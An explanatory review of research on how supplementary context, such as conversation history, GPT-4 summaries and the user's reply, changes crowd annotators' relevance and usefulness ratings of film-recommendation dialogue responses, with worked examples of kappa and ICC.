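# Whether giving annotators extra context changes how they judge AI responses

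## What do annotators see, and what are they asked to judge?

Annotators, or raters, are people who judge AI responses, usually for pay. Developers use their ratings to compare systems and to train new ones. Raters usually did not ask the question themselves, so evaluators often give them supplementary context, meaning information beyond the request and the response, such as earlier turns, a summary of the conversation, or a note on what the user wanted. This context may change the ratings, but it is much harder to establish whether it brings them closer to the user's own view.

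### Why someone else does the judging

The best judge of a response is the person who needed it. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word "gold" for labels from that person and notes that such labels are hard to collect at scale. Search engines can record what people click and how long they stay on a page. Conversations produce little data like this, and *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) points out that interrupting users to ask for a score can spoil the experience. Studies with live users give good information but are expensive, so evaluators send transcripts to people who weren't part of the conversation.

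The outsiders vary a good deal. For *Context Does Matter* (2024), Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke hired 78 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, at about $14 an hour. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) used 46 contractors, paid $35 an hour, who each had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents they graded. A degree helps a rater see whether an answer is correct, but not what a particular user already knew or wanted, and in this study the researchers had written the questions themselves.

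Annotators don't see the user's situation, which leads to both random and systematic errors. When one rater misreads a request and another reads it correctly, averaging their ratings helps. As an example of systematic error, Thomas and colleagues describe people who type a query only to reach a particular website. Raters who don't recognise such queries give no credit for finding the site, and hiring more raters from the same pool repeats the mistake. Without knowing the user's situation, raters can't judge some qualities at all. When Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, had people compare written answers to search queries, they left clarity off the list of criteria because it depends on what the user needs, which nobody had described. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate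 Conversational Recommender Systems?* that the field has barely tested the assumption that an outsider can infer a user's perceptions from a transcript at all.

### One rating, from the screen to the label

*Context Does Matter* uses responses from 40 conversations in ReDial, a collection of over 11,000 conversations in which one person looks for a film and another recommends some, so a human plays the part of the "system". These conversations typically run to 10 or 11 messages.

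In an invented conversation close to one in the study, a user first asks for a dramatic love story made after 2000. The user and the system then chat for several turns about actors and a trip to the cinema. When the user writes "Any other ideas?", the system recommends *The Notebook*.

Each worker reads the instructions and some examples, then sees part of the conversation and a question about the last system response. To judge relevance, the worker first decides whether the response recommends a film and, if it does, marks the film as relevant or not relevant to the user's request. In the version with the least context, the worker sees only the last exchange. The question still includes the words "considering the context of the dialogue", but both of the user's conditions appear several turns earlier, where this worker can't see them.

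Two of the three workers on the item have seen *The Notebook*, think it is a good film and choose "relevant". The third sees no basis for a decision and chooses "not relevant". The response is recorded as relevant by majority vote. That label happens to be right, since the film is a love story from 2004, but the data don't show that two of the workers guessed. To check attention, the researchers also asked each worker to count the messages on the screen and name the last film mentioned. They rejected a tenth of the submitted tasks and collected new labels.

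Annotators do sometimes guess in this way. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, workers reported what they had relied on. Some ticked "guessed", and many drew on their own knowledge even when judging usefulness to someone else. One explained that "the movie seems to be liked by many so it is useful".

### Relevant but not useful

Now let the user answer: "I've already watched that." *The Notebook* still meets both conditions, and it is no help.

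Relevance is how well a response addresses the request, chiefly its topic and stated conditions. In *Context Does Matter*, these included genre, actor and director, and the researchers hid the user's next message from the relevance raters to keep them focused on these criteria. Usefulness is how much the response helps this particular user. When rating usefulness, workers saw the user's next message and chose between three grades. A response can also be useful without being very relevant, as when a user happily takes up a film that has little to do with the original request. In *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation*, Dewan, Gautam and colleagues (2025) sort web results into all four combinations of high and low relevance with high and low usefulness. They test their automatic usefulness labels against the searchers' own ratings, since usefulness depends on the searcher's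 situation.

*When does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2016) confirmed in a laboratory study that outside assessors' relevance labels differ from the usefulness users perceive. It also found that assessors could label usefulness when they had more of the search context.

"Usefulness" means different things in different studies. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, raters also consider whether the response adds information about the recommended film. The top grade on the rating screen in *Context Does Matter* calls for comprehensive and accurate information, diversity and personalisation. A rater who follows that wording could mark down a five-word reply that names exactly the film the user wanted.

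Raters may not judge each quality separately, even when asked to. Müller and colleagues asked crowd workers to take the film seeker's perspective and score ReDial conversations on 18 qualities, including accuracy, usefulness, trust and rapport. Many of the scores were so strongly correlated that the researchers describe a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the separate scores. Usefulness scores may therefore largely reflect whether the rater liked the conversation.

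### What evaluators add to the screen

Supplementary context comes in several kinds. They differ in who wrote them, and so in how they go wrong.

- Earlier turns are the words of the user and the system, but a researcher decides how many to show. *Context Does Matter* compared none, three and seven. A cut in the wrong place removes the condition that matters, while a long history is tiring to read and may contain wishes the user has since dropped.
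- A summary is someone's retelling. In *Context Does Matter* the writer was GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, with instructions to halve the length. The researchers discarded any summary that mentioned fewer than two-thirds of the films in the conversation, and had to regenerate 15. That catches missing titles. It doesn't catch a summary with the right titles and the wrong account of which one the user liked. GPT-4 sometimes confused the order of events, and workers complained that the summaries failed to convey the user's emotion.
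- A stated need describes what the user wants to find or obtain, the information need. Ideally the person with the need writes it. In TREC, a series of search evaluations, assessors who supplied queries also wrote out what they meant: for "hubble telescope achievements", pages dealing only with the telescope's shortcomings and repairs did not count. Lacking such notes, Siro and colleagues used either the first user message with a phrase like "looking for" in it or a GPT-4 sentence beginning "the user wants". The user's own first message goes stale if the user changes course. GPT-4 may omit a condition or add one.
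- The user's reply is the user's own reaction, written after the response, and it can contain a wish that the system had no way of knowing. In an example from *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, a user asks for something light but thought-provoking, similar to *Inception* or *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. The system offers *The Matrix*, and only then does the user ask for Christopher Nolan films. Replies can also be merely polite.
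- A user description lists facts about the person. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators looked at attributes extracted from users' past conversations and decided which ones bore on a new prompt. They chose about 20% of them, whereas AI judges (language models that stand in for human raters) chose 40–60%. So even an accurate profile may be mostly beside the point, and the rater has to work out what to ignore.
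- A reference answer is a model response to compare against. Gienapp and colleagues bought 903 from freelance writers and generated another 903 with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The freelancers worked from 20 retrieved passages per topic and typically put their own expertise at 1 out of 5. Even a sound reference is only one way to answer, and a good response that takes another may look worse beside it.
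- Another verdict is a score or comment from an earlier rater or an AI judge. Any misunderstanding behind it passes to the next rater, whom it may also anchor, that is, pull towards the value already given. Müller and colleagues advise treating an AI judge as a single rater whose scores need averaging and checking like anyone else's.

### How researchers measure agreement

Since the user's own rating is rarely available, researchers often compare raters with each other. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of responses that two raters label the same way.

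But people who guess will also agree some of the time. The statistician Jacob Cohen, as McHugh recounts in an article on the subject, devised the kappa statistic to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates it by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding up the products. Suppose each rater calls 60% of the responses relevant. If they labelled at random in those proportions, both would say "relevant" on 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 of the items and both would say "not relevant" on 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved. With observed agreement of 0.80, it is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58.

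If agreement stays at 80% but each rater calls 90% of the responses relevant, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. An added note that makes raters more generous can therefore lower kappa even if they agree as often as before.

On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, 0.58 counts as "moderate" agreement. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, which applies the scale to doctors' readings of fractures, concedes that the scale's categories are arbitrary.

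The basic form of kappa is poorly suited to scores on a longer scale because it counts 70 and 72 as just as large a disagreement as 70 and 10. For such scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated rather than from error. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, give an example with six measurements of spinal movement. The true values have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so reliability is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8) = 0.43. They suggest calling reliability below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent.

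The ICC comes in ten forms, and the choice of form can decide the result. Some forms measure whether raters give the same score, while others measure only consistency, so a rater who always scores ten points lower than a colleague doesn't lower the ICC. Müller and colleagues analyzed 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations, and the strict form gave an ICC of zero for perceived usefulness. Once their model allowed for some raters being habitually harsher than others, the reliability was 0.28 for a single rating and 0.67 for an average over about five raters. The raters had largely agreed on which conversations were better but disagreed about how high to score them.

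Readers also can't compare a kappa from one study with an ICC from another. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, annotators scored how interesting a response was without seeing the user's reply, and the same scores have an ICC of 0.55 and a kappa of 0.28.

Low agreement is not always the raters' fault. Gienapp and colleagues found that raters reached no clear majority on most criteria for about a fifth of the response pairs. Three experts who judged 30 of these pairs could not reach a reliable verdict either.

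### Why raters can agree and be wrong

Evaluators tend to trust high agreement among annotators more than they should. Added context can raise agreement while lowering validity, which is how well a rating measures what the evaluator wants to measure. Here, that is the response's value to the actual user.

In the *Notebook* example, suppose three raters see the note "The user wants a dramatic love story made after 2000" instead of the conversation. The note is true but omits that the user has already seen the film. Without the user's reply to correct them, all three raters mark the response "very useful". They agree perfectly, but the user would have told them they were wrong.

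The same thing can happen across a whole data set. Suppose two raters lack the information to judge 20 of 100 responses, so each tosses a coin between "useful" and "not useful". On average they will agree on 10 of the 20, and each will be right on 10. If both are then given a note that supports the wrong label on all 20, and both follow it, they will agree on all 20 and be wrong every time. Someone who measured only agreement would conclude that the note had improved the labels.

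*Context Does Matter* measures label quality by how much raters agree, but Siro and colleagues acknowledge that when raters saw the user's first request, the label they often settled on "may not have always been the most accurate". They add that without ratings from actual users, they cannot say which way of presenting the conversation is best. Thomas and colleagues make a similar point about AI judges. If a model matches human labels 80% of the time, the other 20% could be the model's errors or the humans'. They therefore collect a small set of careful labels from real searchers and measure every other source of labels, human or machine, against it.

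## Do summaries and statements of the user's need change ratings of relevance and usefulness?

Yes, but the effect depends on what raters read. In *Context Does Matter*, raters judged fewer responses relevant or useful when they could see the earlier conversation. Seeing a single message in which the user stated a preference made raters agree with each other more. Texts that GPT-4 wrote for the same purpose increased agreement much less. Nobody asked the users which labels were right.

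### Six versions of the same 40 responses

In the first of the experiment's two phases, Siro and colleagues showed workers either none, three or seven of the messages that came before the exchange they were judging. They call seven messages "full" context because that covers nearly all of a typical ReDial conversation. In the second phase, they went back to showing no history and put one short text beside the exchange. This was either a message from the user, GPT-4's statement of what the user needed, or GPT-4's summary of the conversation.

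All six versions used the same 40 responses. In each version, three workers rated each response for relevance and three rated it for usefulness, in separate tasks, for a total of 1,440 ratings. The workers lived in the United States, held Mechanical Turk's "master" status and had an accuracy of at least 97% over 5,000 earlier tasks. They earned $0.40 per task in every version and did not know what the researchers were testing.

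The researchers picked out the user's own message with the ten phrases that people most often used in their first three messages to ask for a film or state a preference. They prompted GPT-4 to write its statement of need from the conversation up to the exchange in question, giving only the user's goal. They also read a random 30% of GPT-4's texts to check whether they were coherent and matched the conversation. The researchers encouraged workers to use the added text when the exchange alone was not enough, but did not require it.

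Two details in the appendix make the summary version harder to interpret. The researchers hid the user's next message from relevance raters, yet the sample summaries describe how users reacted to recommendations. In one, the system recommends *The Notebook*, "but the user has watched it". If raters were judging that recommendation, the summary included the reaction the researchers had tried to hide. A screenshot of the summary version also shows one more exchange than the written description allows. If raters saw that screen, the extra exchange may account for part of the summary's effect.

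*Rethinking the Human-Centered Evaluation of Conversational Systems* (Siro, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, also gives the share of labels that match between versions. The table includes both these shares and the kappas. Its last two columns use the versions that the researchers chose as benchmarks, with seven earlier messages for relevance and three for usefulness.

| What workers saw besides the exchange | Relevance kappa | Usefulness kappa | Relevance labels matching the seven-message version | Usefulness labels matching the three-message version |
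|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 | 60.7% | 42.3% |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 | 68.3% | benchmark |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 | benchmark | 28.1% |
| The user's own message | 0.75 | 0.71 | 69.5% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4's summary | 0.60 | 0.63 | 61.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4's statement of need | 0.51 | 0.53 | 57.5% | 43.2% |

### Without history, raters are more generous

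Workers who saw no conversation history rated more responses as relevant and more as useful than workers who saw three or seven messages. Siro and colleagues describe this as a positivity bias, in which people who lack the evidence to mark a response down tend to approve it. They saw it most often when the user's last message was casual, such as a question about a film mentioned earlier or a request for something similar. For example, a worker who reads only "Any other ideas?" has no basis for marking down the film suggested in reply.

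The paper's introduction states that the entire conversation "yields higher relevance ratings", but the results show the opposite. The introduction is probably missing a word, since the abstract has "higher-quality relevance ratings", and the thesis repeats the error a year later. "Higher-quality" means only that workers agreed more with each other.

Without the users' own ratings, we can't be certain that the generous labels were wrong. Missing evidence also doesn't always make raters generous. In *Less is Less*, Kazai, Mitra and colleagues (2022) studied 12,000 pairs of search queries and web pages from Bing. Experienced raters first judged each page from its address, title and snippet, the short extract shown in search results. They then saw the whole page and could change their ratings.

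The raters changed about 28% of their ratings. They lowered 54% of those and raised 46%, which is about 15 and 13 of every 100 ratings. By their own later judgement, then, their first ratings were slightly generous overall. The sample was far larger than the film study's. Having just given a first answer may have discouraged the raters from making some changes.

Whether missing context raises or lowers ratings seems to depend on what it contains. Kazai and colleagues found that raters were more likely to overrate a page when its snippet was long, and to underrate it when the query was a question. Some pages lacked words from the query, which lowered their ratings, while others had a video that the snippet could not show. In ReDial, the missing context is mostly conditions and films that have already come up, which give a rater reasons to reject a recommendation. According to *A Standardized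 Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset* (2026), a recommended film already appears earlier in the conversation in 11.83% of the test cases. At that rate, a sample of 40 responses would contain about five repeats, and workers who did not see the history could not recognise any of them. So the positivity bias may be real in film conversations but much weaker, or reversed, where the missing context contains reasons to approve.

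### History settles relevance and unsettles usefulness

Agreement on relevance rose with the amount of history, from a kappa of 0.53 to 0.61 and then 0.70. Siro and colleagues attribute this to ReDial users stating their preferences early, which makes workers who see more of the conversation more likely to judge by the same conditions. Agreement among the search raters also rose, from 0.44 with snippets to 0.53 with whole pages on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance.

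Usefulness did not follow this pattern. Kappa rose from 0.64 to 0.68 with three messages of history and fell to 0.56 with seven. Usefulness raters saw the user's next message in every version, so even those without history had the most direct evidence of what the user thought. The experiment therefore measures only what history adds to that message. The same researchers tested the effect of the message itself in a separate experiment, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*.

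The conversation history can conflict with the user's reply. Suppose the system recommends a film that the user has already seen, and the user answers that they will watch it. The decision is easy for a worker who sees only the reply. But a worker who also sees the history has to decide whether it matters more that the user is happy or that the recommendation is redundant, and careful workers can disagree. Siro and colleagues give this as an example of how the full conversation made usefulness harder to judge. If they are right, kappa was lower because the instructions didn't say how to weigh the two, and hiding the history would raise agreement without settling that question.

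The disagreement between versions is more troubling than the drop in kappa. The researchers compared each response's majority label across versions. Relevance labels matched for 58.54% of responses between no history and three messages, 60.98% between no history and seven, and 68.29% between three and seven. Usefulness labels matched for only 14.63% of responses between no history and seven messages (the thesis gives 15.7%). That is six responses out of 41, and the relevance percentages also correspond to whole numbers out of 41, although the paper reports 40 conversations.

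Random noise cannot easily explain so little overlap, because two sets of random labels would match about a third of the time if the three usefulness grades were equally common. Either the history shifted the ratings of many responses in a consistent direction, or something went wrong in processing the labels, such as coding one scale in reverse. The paper also does not specify how the majority vote handled cases where three workers chose three different grades.

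Taken at face value, the figure puts a ceiling on how accurate the labels can be. Suppose each response has one true grade, the one its user would give. Wherever both versions are correct, their labels must match, so

accuracy without history + accuracy with seven messages ≤ 1 + 0.1463

Averaged across the two versions, at most 57% of the grades can therefore be correct. Workers within each version still agreed fairly well, with kappas of 0.64 and 0.56, but the grades they agreed on mostly differed between the versions.

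### The user's own words and GPT-4's

Agreement was highest in the experiment when workers saw the user's own message, with a kappa of 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness. GPT-4's summary raised agreement on relevance from 0.53 to 0.60 but barely changed agreement on usefulness. With GPT-4's statement of the user's need, kappa was 0.51 for relevance, about the same as without it, and 0.53 for usefulness, well below the 0.64 that workers reached with only the exchange and the reply.

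Siro and colleagues conclude that automatically generated context improves agreement and that language models can therefore reduce how much workers have to read. The first claim rests largely on the user's message, which a person wrote and which is "automatically generated" only in the sense that software selected it. The second claim doesn't follow, because the texts written by a language model led to one modest gain, one clear loss and two changes of 0.02 or less.

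Siro's thesis goes further and concludes that summaries from language models can effectively replace the full conversation, with comparable agreement. For relevance, however, kappa was 0.60 with the summary and 0.70 with seven messages, and the same chapter describes agreement with GPT-4's texts as "substantially lower". For usefulness, kappa was higher with the summary (0.63 against 0.56), but only because agreement with the full history was so poor. Three messages of real conversation gave slightly higher kappas than the summary on both questions.

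The differences in the labels themselves are small. Workers rated 60% of responses relevant (24 of 40) when they had the summary, and 52.5% (21) when they had GPT-4's statement of the user's need. They marked 60% of responses "not useful" (24 of 40) with the user's own message, 47.5% (19) with the statement of need and 45% (18) with the summary. Siro and colleagues take the summary's larger share of useful ratings as a sign that it gave workers pertinent information, but in the first phase they treated a larger share of positive ratings as bias. The share of positive ratings cannot show which labels are better.

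A difference in kappa can also look larger than the underlying difference in raw agreement. If individual ratings split in about the same proportions as the majority labels, kappas of 0.60 and 0.51 correspond to raw agreement of about 81% and 76%. For a typical pair of workers, this is a difference of two responses in 40. The researchers report that every kappa differs significantly from zero, meaning workers agreed more than they would by chance, but they did not test whether the kappas differ from each other.

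The advantage of the user's own message over GPT-4's texts is larger and holds for both questions, so it deserves more confidence. Its advantage over the full conversation is less certain because it depends on the measure. Kappa for relevance is 0.75 with the user's message and 0.70 with seven earlier messages, but Kendall's tau, which measures how closely workers agree on the order of the responses, is 0.54 with the message and 0.61 with the full conversation.

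High agreement could simply mean that one short sentence gave all three workers the same narrow test to apply. Comparing their labels with those given after reading the full conversation partly checks this. For relevance, the labels matched 69.5% of the time when workers read the user's message and 60.7% when they saw no history. That gain of three or four responses suggests that the message led workers to labels close to those they would have given after reading everything. With each of the two GPT-4 texts, the number of matches was within about one response of the number with no history.

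For usefulness, the order changes. The summary's labels matched the benchmark most closely, at 53.0%, compared with 47.3% for the user's own message, so the version with the highest agreement was not the best match. The benchmark is itself questionable, because the researchers chose the three-message version partly for its high agreement. The three-message labels match the seven-message labels only 28% of the time, so a different benchmark could change which version matches best.

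The user's message probably worked well partly because users in ReDial tend to keep one preference throughout, so their first request still describes what they want several turns later. Siro and colleagues recommend using language models instead for conversations in which preferences change. This is sensible in principle, but they had no set of such conversations to test it on. It is also hard to tell why GPT-4's statements of need did so badly, because the appendix includes five summaries but no statements of need. The researchers attribute the poor results to GPT-4 sometimes misrepresenting the conversations.

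### The workers differed as well as the texts

Each worker could take part in up to three versions. Some may have judged the same response twice with different information and remembered their first answer, which would make the ratings look more similar across versions. Others took part only once, so the versions also differ in who did the rating. Each worker could complete at most ten tasks per batch, so if the researchers posted each set of 120 ratings as one batch, as few as 12 people could have completed it. A couple of unusually strict workers could then have lowered the share of positive labels.

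Müller and colleagues found that people who rate these conversations vary a great deal in strictness. By their formula, the average of three usefulness ratings would have a reliability of about 0.54, just above the level that Koo and Li call poor. The raters in Müller and colleagues' study scored whole conversations on a five-point scale, so the figure doesn't apply exactly here. Still, it suggests that labels from three workers per response are not very reliable, and that confirming a difference of three would take many more responses.

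The natural baseline for the GPT-4 texts is the version with no history, but that version belongs to the first phase. Any difference in ratings between the phases may therefore reflect a change in the pool of workers as well as the effect of the text.

### Summaries in search and fact-checking

Researchers in search and fact-checking often have expert labels, so they can test whether a shorter text makes raters more accurate as well as more consistent. Their summaries condense the document or evidence that raters assess, whereas the ReDial summary condenses the user's situation. A good result in one setting makes a good result in the other more plausible but does not prove it.

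*Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (Roitero, Wright and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the film experiment with a later model. It used 120 political statements that the fact-checking website PolitiFact had rated on a six-level scale from "Pants on Fire" to "True". One group of 100 workers could open full web pages as evidence, and another 100 opened summaries by a small version of Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. Five workers from each group judged each statement.

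Workers who saw summaries agreed with each other significantly more than those who saw full pages, but they were no more accurate. In both groups, 31% of individual judgements matched the experts' level exactly. When the researchers took the most common answer for each statement, accuracy was 42% with full pages and 38% with summaries, a difference of about five statements, which could be due to chance. On average, workers missed the experts' level by 1.27 steps with full pages and 1.30 with summaries. Given the uncertainty in that difference, the average error with summaries could be up to about 0.17 of a step larger or 0.11 smaller than with full pages, so any large harm is unlikely.

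The film study could not rule out this pattern. If Roitero and colleagues had measured only agreement, they would have reported an improvement in quality.

*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which 48 people, nearly all students, each judged the relevance of 120 documents on six search topics. For half the topics they saw whole documents, and for the other half they saw a single paragraph that a program had picked from each document. Accuracy was 72% with paragraphs and 70% with whole documents, a difference that was not statistically significant.

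With paragraphs, participants recognised 68% of the relevant documents, up from 63%, a significant increase. They wrongly accepted 27% of the irrelevant ones, against 26%. Like the film raters, people who saw less text said "relevant" more often, but here most of the extra "relevant" judgements were correct. When ratings rise because raters have less to read, the additional positive ratings are therefore not necessarily errors.

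Rahbariasl chose the paragraphs with a program trained on the official relevance labels, so the selection used information about the correct answers that an ordinary evaluation would not have. Even so, the result resembles the ReDial finding in that the helpful text was an existing passage, which the researchers selected and left unchanged. When GPT-4 and Llama 3 rewrote their material, the gains were smaller or limited to agreement. Only the ReDial study compares the two approaches directly, so these results are a reason to test extracts against summaries but don't yet establish that extracts work better.

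Newer models may produce better summaries than models from 2023 and 2024 did. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) used summaries by the later GPT-4o, but only AI judges read them. A stronger model would probably mix up the order of events less often. But any summary half as long as the original still leaves something out, and it can lose the user's emotion even if it gets every fact right.

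### How much time and effort raters save

Siro and colleagues write that annotation takes less time with generated context than with the full conversation, but they report no timings. The thesis adds that summaries reduce cognitive load, the mental effort of following the conversation, but reports no measurement of it. Both claims are reasonable guesses based on how much workers had to read.

Summaries saved little reading in these conversations. Messages average 14 words, so seven of them come to about 100 words, and the sample summaries run from roughly 35 to 60. A worker therefore reads perhaps 50 fewer words per task and must still read the exchange, the question and the answer options. The user's own message would usually be shorter than a summary, and copying it requires no model and no check for invented details. Summaries might save much more reading in conversations of thousands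 of words, but they would also have to leave out more.

Equal pay may also have affected the comparison. Workers earned $0.40 whether they read seven earlier messages or none, so the full version paid less per minute to anyone who read it properly. Some workers may have skimmed, which could have contributed to the poor agreement on usefulness. The attention checks would catch workers who ignored the screen but not those who read it quickly.

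Where researchers measured time, the savings were moderate. Rahbariasl's participants took 10.59 seconds per paragraph and 14.93 seconds per whole document, a saving of 29%. The saving depended on the time limit. With a limit of 60 seconds, they spent 12.68 seconds on a paragraph and 21.39 on a document. With a limit of 15 seconds, the two times were less than a second apart because the tight deadline already forced people to skim the longer text.

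In the fact-checking study, 600 judgements took 23.67 hours with full pages and 20.50 hours with summaries, or about 142 and 123 seconds each. At that rate, workers with summaries could complete about 15% more judgements in the same time. The paper's conclusion describes the gain as "nearly double", which contradicts its own figures. One likely reason the gain was modest is that workers in both groups went no further than the first link for each statement about 85% of the time, so shortening all ten web pages saved them little.

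## What changes when annotators can read the user's reply?

Raters who can read the user's reply give lower usefulness scores, and they stop treating usefulness and relevance as almost the same thing. They also let the user's pleasure or displeasure affect their relevance scores, though it shouldn't. Siro and colleagues found this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* by comparing ratings of the same responses with and without the reply.

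The user's reply can show whether the response helped, which a summary or a stated need cannot, but the system doesn't have it when it responds. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), which describes a method for training models on such replies, gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and writes "I said YES or NO only". A careful rater could have marked that response down from the request alone. In the earlier example of *The Matrix*, the user didn't ask for Christopher Nolan films until after the recommendation, so a low score measures how the recommendation turned out, including bad luck, rather than how well the system used the information it had.

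Whether annotators should see the user's reply depends on the purpose of the evaluation, and researchers have made different choices. For *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), 40 annotators judged the user's satisfaction using only the conversation before the user's next sentence. The researchers point out that earlier annotation projects did this differently.

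### The same 100 recommendations, with and without the reply

Siro and colleagues took 100 exchanges from ReDial, each from a different conversation. They chose messages in which the user clearly asked for a film or stated a preference, and responses of more than 14 words, which were more likely to explain the recommendation. One group of workers saw the request and the response, and the other also saw the user's next message. In a pilot with 13 exchanges, the researchers had also asked the same person to rate both versions. The average scores for relevance and usefulness were similar, but workers gave less varied reasons, so the researchers assigned workers to versions at random in the main study.

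The 84 workers came from Mechanical Turk. They rated relevance, usefulness, interestingness and explanation quality (how clearly the response justifies its recommendation) in separate tasks. Three workers scored each response on each quality with a slider from 0 to 100, explained their score and ticked the sources they had used. Two experts separately rated the user's satisfaction. Each cell of the table gives the figure without the reply, then with it.

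| Quality | Median score | Kappa between workers | Correlation with experts' satisfaction ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 71 → 65 | 0.70 → 0.57 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
| Usefulness | 70 → 56 | 0.59 → 0.56 | 0.55 → 0.66 |
| Interestingness | 37 → 50 | 0.28 → 0.22 | 0.31 → 0.39 |
| Explanation quality | 25 → 22 | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.44 → 0.42 |

### Usefulness separates from relevance

Without the user's reply, the medians for relevance and usefulness were one point apart and the scores had similar distributions. Workers apparently had so little information that they answered both questions the same way. With the reply, the gap between the medians grew to nine points. Both means fell, but only the drop in usefulness was statistically significant.

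Workers who could read the user's reply gave fewer usefulness scores between 0 and 20 and more between 30 and 70, so the reply did not make them uniformly harsher. Siro and colleagues suggest that some of the lowest scores rose because users were intrigued by films they hadn't asked for.

In an example from Siro's thesis, a user says they like *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, and the system recommends a popular horror comedy from 2017. Three workers who didn't see the user's reply scored the recommendation's usefulness at 70, 55 and 60. Three others read the reply, in which the user explains that they enjoy the director Wes Craven's style and prefer films from the 1980s, and gave scores of 40, 30 and 35. The lower scores more accurately reflect what the user got, but they are a little unfair as a grade for the system, since the request could have meant several things.

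Part of the overall drop may come from the instructions, because Siro and colleagues told workers who saw the user's reply to rely on it when judging usefulness. The 14-point fall in the median therefore reflects the reply and that instruction together, and showing the reply without the instruction might produce a smaller change.

Even with the instruction, not everyone relied on the reply. Many workers said they used it to judge usefulness, and fewer looked films up online, presumably because the user had already given a verdict. But many still drew on their own knowledge, and some ignored the user's reaction in favour of online reviews. The scores with the reply therefore mix the user's reaction with the workers' own opinions.

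Some replies are also hard to interpret. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro and colleagues describe users who answer a recommendation by naming a different film they will watch instead. The system may have prompted that choice or had nothing to do with it.

### The user's approval affects relevance scores

When workers could see the reply, some gave films high relevance scores because the user accepted them, even though they didn't fit the request. Others gave low scores to films that did fit, because the user disliked something about them. These errors pull the average in opposite directions, which may be why mean relevance changed so little. They are easier to see in the agreement between workers, which fell from 0.70 to 0.57 as measured by kappa and from 0.84 to 0.74 as measured by the ICC.

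The examples in the instructions may have encouraged this. Siro reprints the relevance instructions given to an AI judge, which the researchers adapted from the workers' instructions. In the version with the user's reply, the example with a delighted user is scored 90, the one where the user thanks the system but wanted another genre is scored 50, and the one where the user repeats the request is scored 0. In every example, the user's mood matches the relevance of the film. If the workers saw similar examples, they had no example of how to score a relevant film that the user rejects.

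Interestingness was the only quality whose median rose. Here too, the reply may have influenced a judgement that should depend on the response. Workers who didn't see the reply were strict, giving only 2% of responses an average score of 90 or more, compared with 7% among workers who saw it. Siro and colleagues write that replies such as "sounds good" and "you are funny" helped workers agree, but agreement on interestingness, as measured by kappa, fell. The "system" in ReDial is another person, so users may have written some of these warm replies out of politeness.

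The simplest way to keep the user's reply from influencing relevance ratings is to hide it, as the same researchers did in *Context Does Matter*. Annotators need the reply to rate usefulness, so relevance and usefulness should be rated in separate tasks.

### Are the new ratings closer to the user's view?

Siro and colleagues conclude that workers can tailor their usefulness ratings to an individual user once they see the reply. The best evidence for this is that the correlation between usefulness and the experts' satisfaction ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.66. But the two experts were also outsiders reading someone else's conversation, and the researchers write only that they collected the experts' ratings "using the same setup".

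If the experts saw the reply, workers and experts were reacting to the same sentence, and their scores would move closer together even if the user was only being polite. If the experts instead gave separate ratings with and without the reply, each correlation uses a different set of expert ratings, and the rise may partly reflect a change in those ratings. The result would be most convincing if the experts had not seen the reply, because workers and experts would then have reached similar verdicts from different evidence. But it would be odd to hide the reply from experts who were asked whether the user was satisfied.

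The rise itself is also uncertain. With 100 responses, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.67, and the researchers did not report testing whether the two correlations differ. Because both versions cover the same responses, such a test could detect a smaller difference than the interval suggests. The correlation for relevance changed even less, falling from 0.56 to 0.51.

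Ratings from two people are also an unreliable benchmark. In the study by Müller and colleagues, a single crowd worker's satisfaction rating had a reliability of 0.30, which implies about 0.46 for an average of two. Experts may be more reliable than crowd workers. Random errors in the experts' ratings would also tend to weaken both correlations rather than create a gap between them.

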